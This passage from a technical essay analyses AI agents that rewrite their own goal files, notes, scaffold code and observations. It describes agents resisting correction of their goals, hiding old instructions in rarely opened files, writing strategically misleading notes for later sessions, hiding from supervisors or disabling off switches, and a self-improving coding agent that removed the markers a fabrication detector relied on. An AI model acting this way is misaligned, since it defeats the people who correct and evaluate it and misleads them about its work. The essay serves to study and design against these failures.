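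A note that states a goal raises the same question about utility. Suppose an agent changes its instruction file from "resolve customers' problems" to "close as many tickets as possible". If the file is part of the agent, this change resembles utility modification. If training has produced a model that pursues whatever goal the file states, the file is an input and the utility function has not changed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* takes the second approach to agents that receive their goal as an instruction, and adds that fully assessing their goal-directedness requires including the instruction among the variables that utility depends on. The diagram then has two arrows from the file, M → R and M → U. The second lets a write affect utility without passing through the later decision, so the analyst must check whether the agent could gain by giving itself an easier goal.

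Some notes first change an agent's input and later change its decision rule. If a developer trains the next version of the model on an agent's notes, a note influences the next session through the context window and later sessions through the weights. Tallam considers the most consequential threshold in the framework to be the point at which an agent's outputs help reshape its own weights. In the diagram, such a note needs one arrow to the next session's decision and another to the training data. Deleting the file after training keeps the note out of future context windows but doesn't undo its effect on the weights.

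## Writing when the later decision may have a different goal

Two sessions can run on the same weights and still have different goals. A user may give them different instructions, or session 1 may edit the file that sets later sessions' goals. Whether session 1 gains from such an edit depends on how it values a future in which its goal has changed.

### Three ways to value the future

Suppose a support agent's instruction file tells it to resolve customers' problems, and training has produced a model that pursues whatever goal the file states. Session 1 can leave the file alone or replace the goal with one that every outcome satisfies. Session 2 would resolve 70% of tickets under the original goal and 20% under the easy one (these figures are invented). Everitt, Filan and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they would value this edit:

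- A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the goal it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its present goal, but it takes into account that a changed goal or policy will change its later actions.

| Kind of agent | Value of leaving the file alone | Value of the edit |
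|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent leaves the file alone. Despite the name, an "ignorant" agent could have an accurate model of its own ability to change itself and still value its actions this way.

For longer runs, Everitt, Filan and colleagues add up utility over all future steps. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If u_t is the agent's utility function at step t, the value of an action at step t is the expected value of one of these sums over k = t, t + 1, and so on:

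- Hedonistic: Σ γ^(k−t) u_{k+1}
- Ignorant: Σ γ^(k−t) u_t, with the present policy choosing every later action
- Realistic: Σ γ^(k−t) u_t, with each later action chosen by the policy then in force

### The three theorems

Everitt, Filan and colleagues model each action as also specifying the agent's next policy or utility function, and they prove one theorem about each kind of agent.

**Hedonistic agents modify themselves.** A hedonistic agent maximizes its total utility by adopting a utility function that always equals 1. Every term u_{k+1} in its sum is then 1, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum because no term can exceed 1. What the agent does in the world no longer affects the total, so it may do its original task arbitrarily badly. In the worst case, it tries only to survive and to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. It might instead be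 indifferent to being switched off.

**Ignorant agents may modify themselves.** An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the successor they specify at one point. The agent predicts its later actions from its present policy, so the choice of successor does not affect the prediction. Nor does it affect what the agent expects to observe or how it scores the result. The agent may therefore damage itself by accident, because it has no reason to avoid a successor that acts badly.

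**Realistic agents make only harmless modifications.** If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at step t chooses optimal actions, and consider a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so naming this successor has a lower expected value than naming the original policy, and an agent choosing optimally would not do it. The successor it does name must therefore also act optimally, and the same argument applies at the next step.

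This theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so a successor could have a bad rule for a situation that never arises. The agent may also adopt a faster program that behaves the same way. The theorem does not require the agent's designers to penalise self-modification.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that a similar agent would keep its policy, assuming it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an ignorant agent also keeps its policy under this assumption, because it is indifferent and never sees a strict improvement. Their own theorem does not depend on how the agent breaks ties.

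It does depend on perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allow each choice to fall short of the best one by up to ε. They measure the loss as the value that the agent could still obtain from step t onwards minus the value it does obtain. In the worst case, this loss is roughly

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

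An agent that discounts the future gives little weight to harm that starts many steps ahead. It can therefore accept a successor that will eventually act very badly, and by the agent's present calculation this is only a small error. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss given by the formula is about 0.1 at step 23 and reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67.

An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does not deteriorate in this way. With errors in utility of up to 0.01 at each step, its worst-case loss is about 0.2 however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues stress that these results are worst cases and don't show that a typical agent would decline, but they do mean that a near-perfect agent can't rely on the theorem for realistic agents.

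The theorems show what an agent would gain under each way of valuing the future. They cannot determine which kind of agent a language model resembles, because a language model has no explicit value function.

### Realistic agents resist correction

A realistic agent protects its goal even if that goal is wrong. If designers misspecify the utility function and later try to fix it, the agent gains by preventing the fix. Suppose the support agent's file says to close as many tickets as possible, and session 1 learns that the user plans to change this to resolving customers' problems. If session 2 would close 90% of tickets under the old instruction and 60% under the new one, session 1 can gain 0.3 by its own measure if it blocks the change. It might copy the old instruction into files that the user rarely opens.

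Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe two related problems. Some designs let an agent learn what people want by updating its utility function as evidence arrives. A realistic agent with such a design would modify itself to stop learning, since later updates would lead it away from its present goal. Designers may also make an agent try unfamiliar actions so that it doesn't settle on a wrong picture of the world. This exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

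### A separate decision-maker for each session

To show this in a causal influence diagram, the analyst gives each session its own decision and its own utility node. Let G1 be the goal stored when session 1 begins and G2 the goal stored when session 2 begins. A1 and A2 are the sessions' actions, S is the state of the world after session 2, and U1 is how well S meets G1. The path that matters is:

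A1 → G2 → A2 → S → U1

As with the changing reward function described earlier, session 1 can influence the outcome by changing what session 2 aims for. Session 2 has its own utility node, U2, with arrows from G2 and S. If session 1's utility counts only what happens before session 1 ends, there is no arrow from S to U1, and the path through S to U1 disappears.

There is also no arrow from G2 to U1, because session 1 judges the outcome by the goal it started with. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. In a standard reinforcement learning agent, the reward function in force at each step computes that step's reward. This adds a shorter path, A1 → G2 → reward, along which the agent can gain by making its goal easier. Judging the outcome by the starting goal removes this path but leaves the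 longer one.

Agents of this design may undo their own work when their goal changes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks into a goal area, then removes them to make room for diamonds when its reward function changes. They call this behaviour time-inconsistent and present two ways of planning for it.

A planner that considers its future change of goal works backwards from the last step. For each goal that might apply by then, it predicts what the later decision-maker would do and uses these predictions to choose its present action. This planner is a newer form of the realistic agent, and it still has an incentive to influence G2.

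A planner that ignores the change in its goal evaluates whole policies by its present goal, G1, even though its goal at the next step, G2, will determine its next action, A2. In the diagram of what the agent is optimising, A2 follows G1 and there is no arrow from G2 to A2, so the planner has no incentive to influence G2.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid game. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user on the grid corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

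| Agent | How it treats the reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning agent | Changes it to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by its current function and considers changes | Avoids both the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Judges by its current function and ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |

The planner that ignores changes gathers diamonds because it does not avoid the user, who corrects it. But it has no incentive to seek correction either, so it would have kept gathering rocks if its shortest route had missed the user.

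In the 2016 theorems, this indifference is mainly a danger, since an ignorant agent may damage itself. In the later work it is also an advantage, because the user can change the goal without resistance. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, the choice depends on whether protecting the goal from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The same choice applies to an instruction file: a session that ignores future changes won't resist a user's edit, but it may carelessly overwrite the goal while tidying the file.

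The learning algorithm can determine which kind of planner results. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another, for example when a supervisor steps in. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, take these interventions into account. The resulting agent may have an incentive to hide from the supervisor, disable an off switch in advance, or choose actions that do not trigger an intervention.

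Q-learning, by contrast, converges on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Its update rule assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next step, whatever it actually does. For the same reason, it does not learn to avoid damage that would stop it from carrying out its choices. Langlois and Everitt also find that another algorithm, Sarsa, ignores interventions if it updates on the action the policy selected, but not if it updates on the action actually carried out.

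These results concern changes to actions, not to goals. They apply to a changed goal only insofar as it makes a later action differ from the one the earlier policy would have chosen.

### Three assumptions about the stored goal

A planner that considers future changes has an incentive on G2, but the path alone doesn't establish that it wants to keep the goal as it is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prove that preservation is its only possible incentive if three assumptions hold:

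- The goal is private. It affects the world only through the agent's later actions.
- The goal is uninformative about the world. Knowing it does not help anyone predict what will happen next.
- The goal is not itself rewarded. Utility depends on the state of the world, not on what the stored goal says at the time.

Under these assumptions, session 1 can gain from G2 only through A2, and only by making session 2 serve session 1's goal. "Preserve" is used loosely here, since session 1 could accept new wording, or even a different goal, as long as every action that is best under the new goal is also best under the old one.

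For a planner that ignores future changes, the first and last assumptions are enough to rule out any incentive on the goal. Such a planner plans as though later decision-makers will not see the new goal, so it can't expect them to learn anything from that goal.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues remark that these assumptions are easy to miss. For instance, if other agents can read an agent's goal, the agent may gain by changing that goal to convince them it will cooperate. Hibbard's proof contains a similar but stricter condition, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.

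### Why an instruction file breaks them

An ordinary instruction file is not private. Users open it, and OpenClaw's template asks the agent to tell them when it changes the file. This creates a path that does not pass through the later session's reading of the file:

file → user → permissions → outcome

Suppose the agent completes 70% of its tasks with limited permissions and would complete 90% with broader ones. The user will grant the broader permissions if the file says that the agent always asks before deleting anything. Following this rule would lower its success rate by 5 percentage points. Adding the rule to the file therefore raises the success rate from 70% to 85%, even though the agent's original goal did not include asking. An analyst who assumed that the goal was private would predict that the agent would not edit the file.

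The file is usually informative too, because it mixes facts with aims. It might contain the aim "repair the faulty module" next to the fact that module B fails more often than module A. When the failure rates change, session 1 gains by updating the line about them, for the same reason that it gains by leaving an accurate note. A sentence such as "Refunds under $20 are not worth disputing" is both a claim about costs and an instruction to later sessions. If a session rewrites it, a reader cannot tell from the edit alone whether the session was correcting a fact or changing a goal.

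The last assumption fails if the user rates the agent on the file's contents, or if the file includes a target for its own contents, such as staying under 200 lines. The agent in session 1 can then gain by deleting text, including text that states the original goal.

The analyst can recover part of the result by drawing separate nodes for the aims, the facts and the user. Preservation then applies to the aims, as long as no arrow leads from them to the user or to utility. The decision to edit still needs arrows to both the aims and the facts, because one edit can change both.

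### A writer who wants module A repaired

So far, session 1 has tried to change the goal that session 2 will have. It may also have to accept a different goal and try to influence session 2 through what it believes. Suppose that in the two-module example session 1 gets a utility of 1 if session 2 repairs module A and 0 otherwise, whichever module is faulty. Session 2 still wants to repair the faulty one. The diagram now has two utility nodes:

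- R → U1, for the writer
- R → U2 and F → U2, for the reader

Every path from the note to the writer's utility passes through R, just as before. But R now belongs to a decision-maker with another goal, so the writer's incentive is no longer purely to inform. Its payoff depends on how it writes and how far session 2 trusts it:

| Note and response | Writer's expected utility | Reader's expected utility |
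|---|---|---|
| The reader ignores the note and repairs B | 0 | 0.6 |
| The note is truthful and the reader believes it | 0.4 | 1 |
| The writer commits to its best disclosure rule | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The writer always names A and the reader always believes it | 1 | 0.4 |

The 0.8 comes from a rule that tells the truth whenever A is faulty and lies some of the time when B is. Let q be the probability that the note names A when B is faulty. The note then names A correctly with probability 0.4 and wrongly with probability 0.6q. A reader who knows the rule and finds a note naming A gives the following probability to a fault in A:

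0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

The reader is willing to repair A if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.6q ≤ 0.4, or q ≤ 2/3. At q = 2/3, the note names A with probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the reader repairs A each time. No rule can get A repaired more often if the reader knows the rule. Such a reader repairs A only when A is at least as likely to be faulty as B, so A must be faulty in at least half of the cases where it is repaired. Since A is faulty 40% of the time, it can be repaired at most 80% of the time.

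At exactly q = 2/3, the reader is indifferent after a note naming A, and the calculation relies on it then doing what the writer prefers. If it did not, the writer could lie slightly less often and get almost 0.8. The reader does no better than without a note. It correctly repairs A in 40% of all cases and B in 20%, for a total of 0.6.

The method comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

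Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result once it is known, but Session 1 can. When it learns that B is faulty, the rule requires it to name B one time in three. Naming B gives it nothing and naming A would give it 1, so it has a reason to break the rule.

Without commitment, the writer gets 0 from an optimal reader who foresees this. The writer gains the same from a repair of A whichever module is faulty, so it uses only the notes most likely to get A repaired. Across these notes, the probability the reader assigns to a fault in A must average 0.4. At least one note therefore leaves that probability at 0.4 or lower, and the reader repairs B. The writer would not use that note if another were more likely to get A repaired, so none of its notes can get A repaired.

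The result of 1 requires a reader that ignores the writer's goal. This result may be closer than the 0 to how language-model agents behave, since they often follow stored text closely. A model that has learned to trust its own notes will repair A whenever that is what's written in the note, even if a user gave it a reason to lie in the earlier session.

### Can shared weights make the rule binding?

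Frozen weights look like a form of commitment. They determine how session 1 will respond to each fault report before anyone knows which module is faulty, and session 1 can't change them. Session 2 also runs on these weights, so it might work out what it would have written in session 1's position. The prosecutor example needs both a fixed rule and a reader who knows it.

But the fixed rule may not be the one that yields 0.8. If session 1 reasons about its situation before it writes, the weights may lead it to name A every time. Because session 2 has the same weights, it could then predict this from its own reasoning and ignore the note, in which case session 1 would get 0.

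The 0.8 rule requires someone to choose the writer's whole rule at once, allowing for how the reader will respond. A developer could do this in training, but a session that has already seen the fault report could not. If training instead rewarded session 1 separately for each repair of A while session 2's behaviour stayed the same, it would favour always naming A. A developer who wanted correct repairs would train the writer to tell the truth, which gives the writer 0.4.

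Session 2 must also have access to session 1's goal. If that goal came from a user's prompt that the scaffold did not save, session 2 cannot reconstruct it from the shared weights alone. Shared weights therefore make commitment possible in principle but are not sufficient for it.

Two other arrangements can take its place. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) assume that the receiver can see how often each message occurs but cannot check how the sender chooses individual messages. If session 2 had a long record of notes about many machines, it could check that 80% named A. Session 1 could then avoid detection only by keeping that share unchanged, which would limit it to swapping notes between machines. Swapping gains it nothing, because it earns the same from a repair of A whichever module is faulty. Lin and Liu prove that visible frequencies are enough to support the full-commitment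 result for any sender whose payoff does not depend on the facts.

This support is fragile, because session 1 also loses nothing by swapping notes. It could name A on a random 80% of machines, which would make the notes worthless to session 2. It would have a reason to do so if it earned even a little extra whenever the machine stayed broken. Lin and Liu show the same problem with a car dealer who values unsold good cars more than unsold bad ones. The dealer can fail the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones without changing the overall pass rate. Buyers anticipate this, so the dealer cannot credibly tell them anything useful.

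The other substitute is evidence that the writer can withhold but not forge. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) study a sender who does not know the facts at first, runs tests in private, and shows the receiver only the results it likes. They prove that the sender can still do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one test and if the receiver has a response to unexpected disclosures that is no better for the sender than the intended outcome. For a writer who wants A repaired, repairing B is such a response.

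Suppose, then, that session 1 does not know the fault but can run two independent tests of its own design, with results that the scaffold signs. Each test always points to A when A is faulty, and points to A with probability x when B is. Session 1 shows a result pointing to A if it gets one. To reach 0.8, it must get at least one such result in two-thirds of the cases where B is faulty:

1 − (1 − x)² = 2/3

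This gives x of about 0.42, compared with 2/3 for a single test. The test has to be more accurate when session 1 can run it twice, because session 2 knows that session 1 may have left out an unfavourable result. Arieli and Stewart show that the same approach works when the receiver does not know how many tests the sender could run. Signed results do not help in this way if session 1 learns about the fault directly, as in the basic example, and can write whatever it likes.

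## Agents that edit their own tools and scaffold code

An agent that rewrites its scaffold code changes the rule behind its later decisions, which is self-modification under the default classification. Several research systems now have agents do this repeatedly, and most use test scores to choose which versions to build on. The resulting code depends on what the agent is trying to achieve with each edit and on which edits score well.

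### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with one coding agent that runs on a frozen language model. It has a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent. A search program draws an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
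2. Diagnose its failures. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the task's hidden tests. It then writes a request for one general improvement.
3. Edit the code. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child. It attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents attempt a further 140.
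5. Add it to the archive. Any child that runs and can still edit code goes in, even if it scores below its parent.

Let α be the share of tasks an agent has solved and n the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if both have the same number of children.

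In a causal influence diagram, each version of the code has its own node, so the cycle becomes a chain. Let C1 be the parent's code, T1 its attempts at the benchmark, and E1 its edit. C2, T2 and S2 are the child's code, attempts and score:

C1 → T1 → diagnosis → E1 → C2 → T2 → S2 → next parent

An arrow also runs from C1 to E1, because the parent's code affects how the parent edits. If the child becomes a parent, C2 affects the next edit in the same way.

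One edit in the SWE-bench experiment replaced the overwriting tool with one that swaps a single piece of text for another. Other edits had the scaffold make several attempts at a task and use another model call to pick the best. The weights stayed the same, but the edited code gave the model different inputs and actions, so the child handled the same task differently from its parent.

The agents cannot edit the search program, which chooses parents and maintains the archive. The choice of the next parent is therefore a chance node that depends on the scores. Many edits do damage. In the SWE-bench experiment, only 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code. The theorem that realistic agents make only harmless modifications assumes optimal choices, so it does not show that these agents' edits are harmless.

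### From the 2025 scores to the present

In 2025, 80 cycles raised the agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of reported problems in real Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the system removed. These scores come from subsets of the two benchmarks, on which the starting agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%:

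| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. It gained 19 when the starting agent made every edit, but only 3 without the archive of earlier versions. In this experiment, being able to return to many earlier versions mattered more than having agents improve their own editing.

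Other systems change one part of the cycle. In SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns and colleagues, the best agent so far makes the next edit, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses each parent agent by the pooled success rate of that agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do.

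*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley rule but gives the editing agent more evidence. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

*Hyperagents* (2026) makes more of the cycle editable. The Darwin system has a fixed procedure for diagnosing failures and requesting changes. In a hyperagent, the part that produces later versions belongs to the same program as the part that performs tasks, and it can rewrite itself. An edit can therefore change how the system makes all its later edits:

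edit → editing procedure → later edits

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) compares three systems that start from an agent that solves 60.0% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin system reaches 86.7% and the Huxley system 88.3%. The paper's own system, ELITE, reaches 85.6% without running any of its new versions on benchmark tasks during the search. The highest and lowest results differ by fewer than two tasks.

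### What an edit aims at and what selection favours

Zhang and colleagues instruct o1 to propose a change that would improve the agent's general coding ability, and the parent receives the proposal as its task. If the parent simply tries to do this task well, its utility depends on the new code but not on the benchmark score:

E1 → C2 → how well the code meets the request

Such a parent has no instrumental control incentive on the score, but the score still determines which versions have descendants. Selection can therefore favour code that raises the score without improving the ability the score is meant to measure.

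Suppose that every edit is a sincere attempt to improve the agent, but one edit in a hundred happens to interfere with the scoring and gives the child the highest score in the archive. After 80 edits, the probability that this has happened at least once is

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 0.55

A developer who then releases the highest-scoring agent will probably release one with this defect, although no agent made an edit for that purpose.

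Choosing parents by score adds to the problem. Suppose the archive holds 99 agents that score 40% and one defective agent that scores 90%, and none of them has children. By the formula above, the defective agent has a 3.6% chance of being the next parent, compared with 1% if the choice ignored scores. Its children will usually inherit the defect.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition helps locate the pressure to interfere with the scoring. If interfering lowered the score, a parent following a fixed request might still write the same code, but the search as a whole would adapt because versions that interfered would leave fewer descendants. An analyst can therefore find that the search has an incentive to influence the scoring without finding one in any single edit.

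A developer could measure the two pressures separately by collecting many proposed edits before scoring any of them and checking what share would interfere with the scoring. If this share rises when the editing agent learns how the scoring works, the agent's aims are probably contributing. If the share is higher among the edits that later versions build on than among all the proposals, selection is contributing.

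Selection can also fit code to the conditions of the search without cheating. The Darwin system's Polyglot search tested its agents with OpenAI's o3-mini and roughly doubled that model's score. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 33.3% and the starting agent 32.0%. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but most of the gain appears to be specific to o3-mini. Their SWE-bench result is much better evidence of generalisation. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%.

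### The descendant that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in their agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case it invented a log of passing tests. They ran a separate search of 150 cycles to reduce this behaviour, and observed one descendant that raised its score by defeating the measurement.

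The scaffold recorded each real tool call with special markers. A detector then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points. An agent could score more than 1 only if the detector found no fabrication in its log, and could score 2 only if it also made a tool call in every response.

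Agent 114 in the archive reached a perfect score after only two edits in its line of descent. The second edit removed the markers from the record of tool calls, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still fabricate tool output, but the detector could no longer detect it. Another agent scored 1.67 without removing the markers. Its line of descent improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting fabricated tool output from the text.

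The diagram has two paths from the edit to the score:

edit → fabricated tool calls → score

edit → markers → score

The developers wanted improvement along the upper path, but agent 114 used the lower one. The editable code included the markers that the detector relied on, though not the detector itself.

It is unclear whether the agent meant to defeat the detector, though selection would have rewarded the edit either way. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, so the agent could have been innocently tidying the log. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detector's code from the editing agent. But the agent had been told to leave the markers alone, so it had reason to think they mattered.

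Zhang and colleagues also found that agents exploited the measure more often when the detector's code was visible. They give no rates, but the difference suggests that exploitation depends on what the editing agent knows as well as on selection. Hiding the detector removes an information link into the edit but leaves the arrow from the score to the next parent, so an edit that defeats the detector by accident still gains descendants. The same limit applies to AIDE², which, as Darzi and colleagues describe it, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

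Selection can act before an edit runs. Darzi and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the scores of 96 earlier edits and used it to choose which new edits to try. With GPT-4o on held-out programming problems, the agents their method produced averaged 87.0%, compared with 85.1% for a version of Huxley selection. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the advantage is uncertain. If some of the 96 edits had scored well by defeating the measurement, the predictor could favour new edits that resemble them.

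ELITE removes benchmark scores from the search. It makes several different edits to the same parent program, has the language model read the results, and combines the changes that seem compatible. Fixed checks then confirm that the combined program runs and can call its tools. Gaming the benchmark doesn't help a program survive this process, but code that only looks useful to the model can still get through. Performance collapsed in a test without the fixed checks.

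### When the evaluator can change too

A search that edits its own standards needs something outside it to correct them. The 1980s program EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on a user to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules.

Keeping the evaluator fixed also has a drawback, because a search can produce agents that satisfy it completely. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had agents write scientific papers for an AI reviewer. With a fixed reviewer, the search ended with a writer that had all 75 of its validation papers accepted. That reviewer agreed with human decisions on real papers only 78% of the time, so its approval was weak evidence of quality.

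Their system places the writer, the reviewer and the agent that edits them in one editable program. Only the program that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed. Without further limits, this would open a path to higher scores that does not require better papers:

edit → reviewer → later scores → which writers survive

A single edit can also affect both an agent and the AI that grades it. Iacob and colleagues applied the system to coding, with an AI reviewer grading the coder's changes. Edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared made up 90% of accepted edits on Polyglot and 83% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long programming tasks.

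To limit these paths, Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs. One frozen reviewer scores all the writers during an epoch, so an edit cannot change the standard it is judged by during that epoch. At the end of the epoch, candidate reviewers judge a fixed set of papers with known human decisions. A candidate replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on this set by a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values that fit the evidence. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

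The path that determines the next reviewer therefore runs through the human decisions:

edit → reviewer → agreement with human decisions → next reviewer

Being lenient towards the system's own writers does not help a reviewer win this comparison. Iacob and colleagues prove that if each accuracy estimate is wrong by at most η, a replacement can lower true accuracy on the human-labelled set by at most 2η, so errors of up to 3 percentage points allow a loss of at most 6 points. This guarantee covers only the labelled papers, so a reviewer could match the human decisions and still be too lenient on papers written by AI.

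A reviewer from a search with a fixed evaluator was biased toward AI-written papers, accepting them 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The remedy is to collect the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and reward later reviewers for rejecting them. These rejections make up a quarter of a reviewer's score, and agreement with the human decisions makes up the rest.

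The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the papers by the system's writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer. Equal acceptance rates show equal strictness only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which the experiment did not establish. The remedy also rewards rejecting any good papers that the old reviewer had accepted.

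A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the best writer from the search in which reviewers changed, compared with 21.8% of papers from the fixed-evaluator system. No human experts judged the papers, so the gain could partly reflect preferences that AI reviewers share.

On DeepSWE, the system's best coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), while the fixed-evaluator system's best coder solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. The reviewer's judgement probably doesn't explain the difference. The search had already produced its best coder before the final reviewer took over, and each earlier reviewer accepted more than 80% of the changes that failed the benchmark's tests. The shared code may have helped more, since the first edit in that coder's line of descent improved the instructions for both the reviewer and the coder.

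Replacing reviewers according to ground truth eventually produced one that was better at telling good code from bad, though it also rejected much of the good code. On changes that earlier reviewers had also judged, the final reviewer accepted 19% of the failing ones and 47% of the passing ones, while the earlier reviewers had accepted 85% and 89%.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak, noisy or biased set of human decisions would let reviewers drift from one epoch to the next. Even a good set, which keeps reviewers accurate, ties them to the human judges' standards, including any mistakes the judges made.

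### Requiring proof before a rewrite

The original Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, makes a rewrite only after proving that it would increase expected utility. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), it reasons from axioms that describe its hardware, initial state, environment, rewards and costs, and utility function, together with rules for handling uncertainty. In place of a test score, the diagram has a proof:

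proposed rewrite → proof → new code

A version with accidental defects gains no advantage in this system by scoring well by luck, because the proof concerns expected utility and not performance on a sample of tasks. However, the proof does not correct a badly chosen goal in the axioms. If they defined utility as the output of the marker detector, the machine might be able to prove that removing the markers was beneficial.

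Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing because, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system is beneficial. Even an extra tool for running tests might help one language model but make another perform worse. A proof would have to cover how a model with billions of frozen weights would behave when given the new tool.

A theorem in the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper links the two approaches. Under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of how well each agent's descendants would perform is enough to implement the original Gödel machine. One assumption is that repeated tests of the same agent on the same task have a fixed probability of success. The Red Queen system can satisfy this only within an epoch. Every practical system also has to estimate descendants' performance from a limited number of tests.

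*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that replacing proof with search does not escape the theoretical limits on evaluation if the process proposing changes can adapt to the evaluator. The argument uses programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions, and applies to test suites, learned reward models and automated reviewers. The result concerns what such programs can do in principle, so it does not estimate how often a search over real scaffold code would find one.

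## Writing the evidence one will later read

An agent can change what it will observe without changing its goal or its code. If its utility depends on those observations, false ones may give it more utility than true ones. An agent can influence its later observations through stored notes, because one session can write the evidence that a later session, or whoever scores the work, will use to judge how it went.

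### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe the problem in its simplest form. They imagine an environment with two parts. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, which passes through a device called the delusion box before it reaches the agent. The agent receives

o = d(a, oᵉ)

One component of the agent's action a affects the inner environment, and the other is the program d that the box runs. At the start, d passes every observation on unchanged. The program is not an input to the inner environment, so nothing in that environment reacts to what the agent does with the box. Using the box is not self-modification under the test given earlier, since the agent's decision rule stays the same and only its inputs change.

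Whether an agent uses the box depends on what gives it utility:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward number contained in each observation | Sets the number to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that shows this |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
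| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

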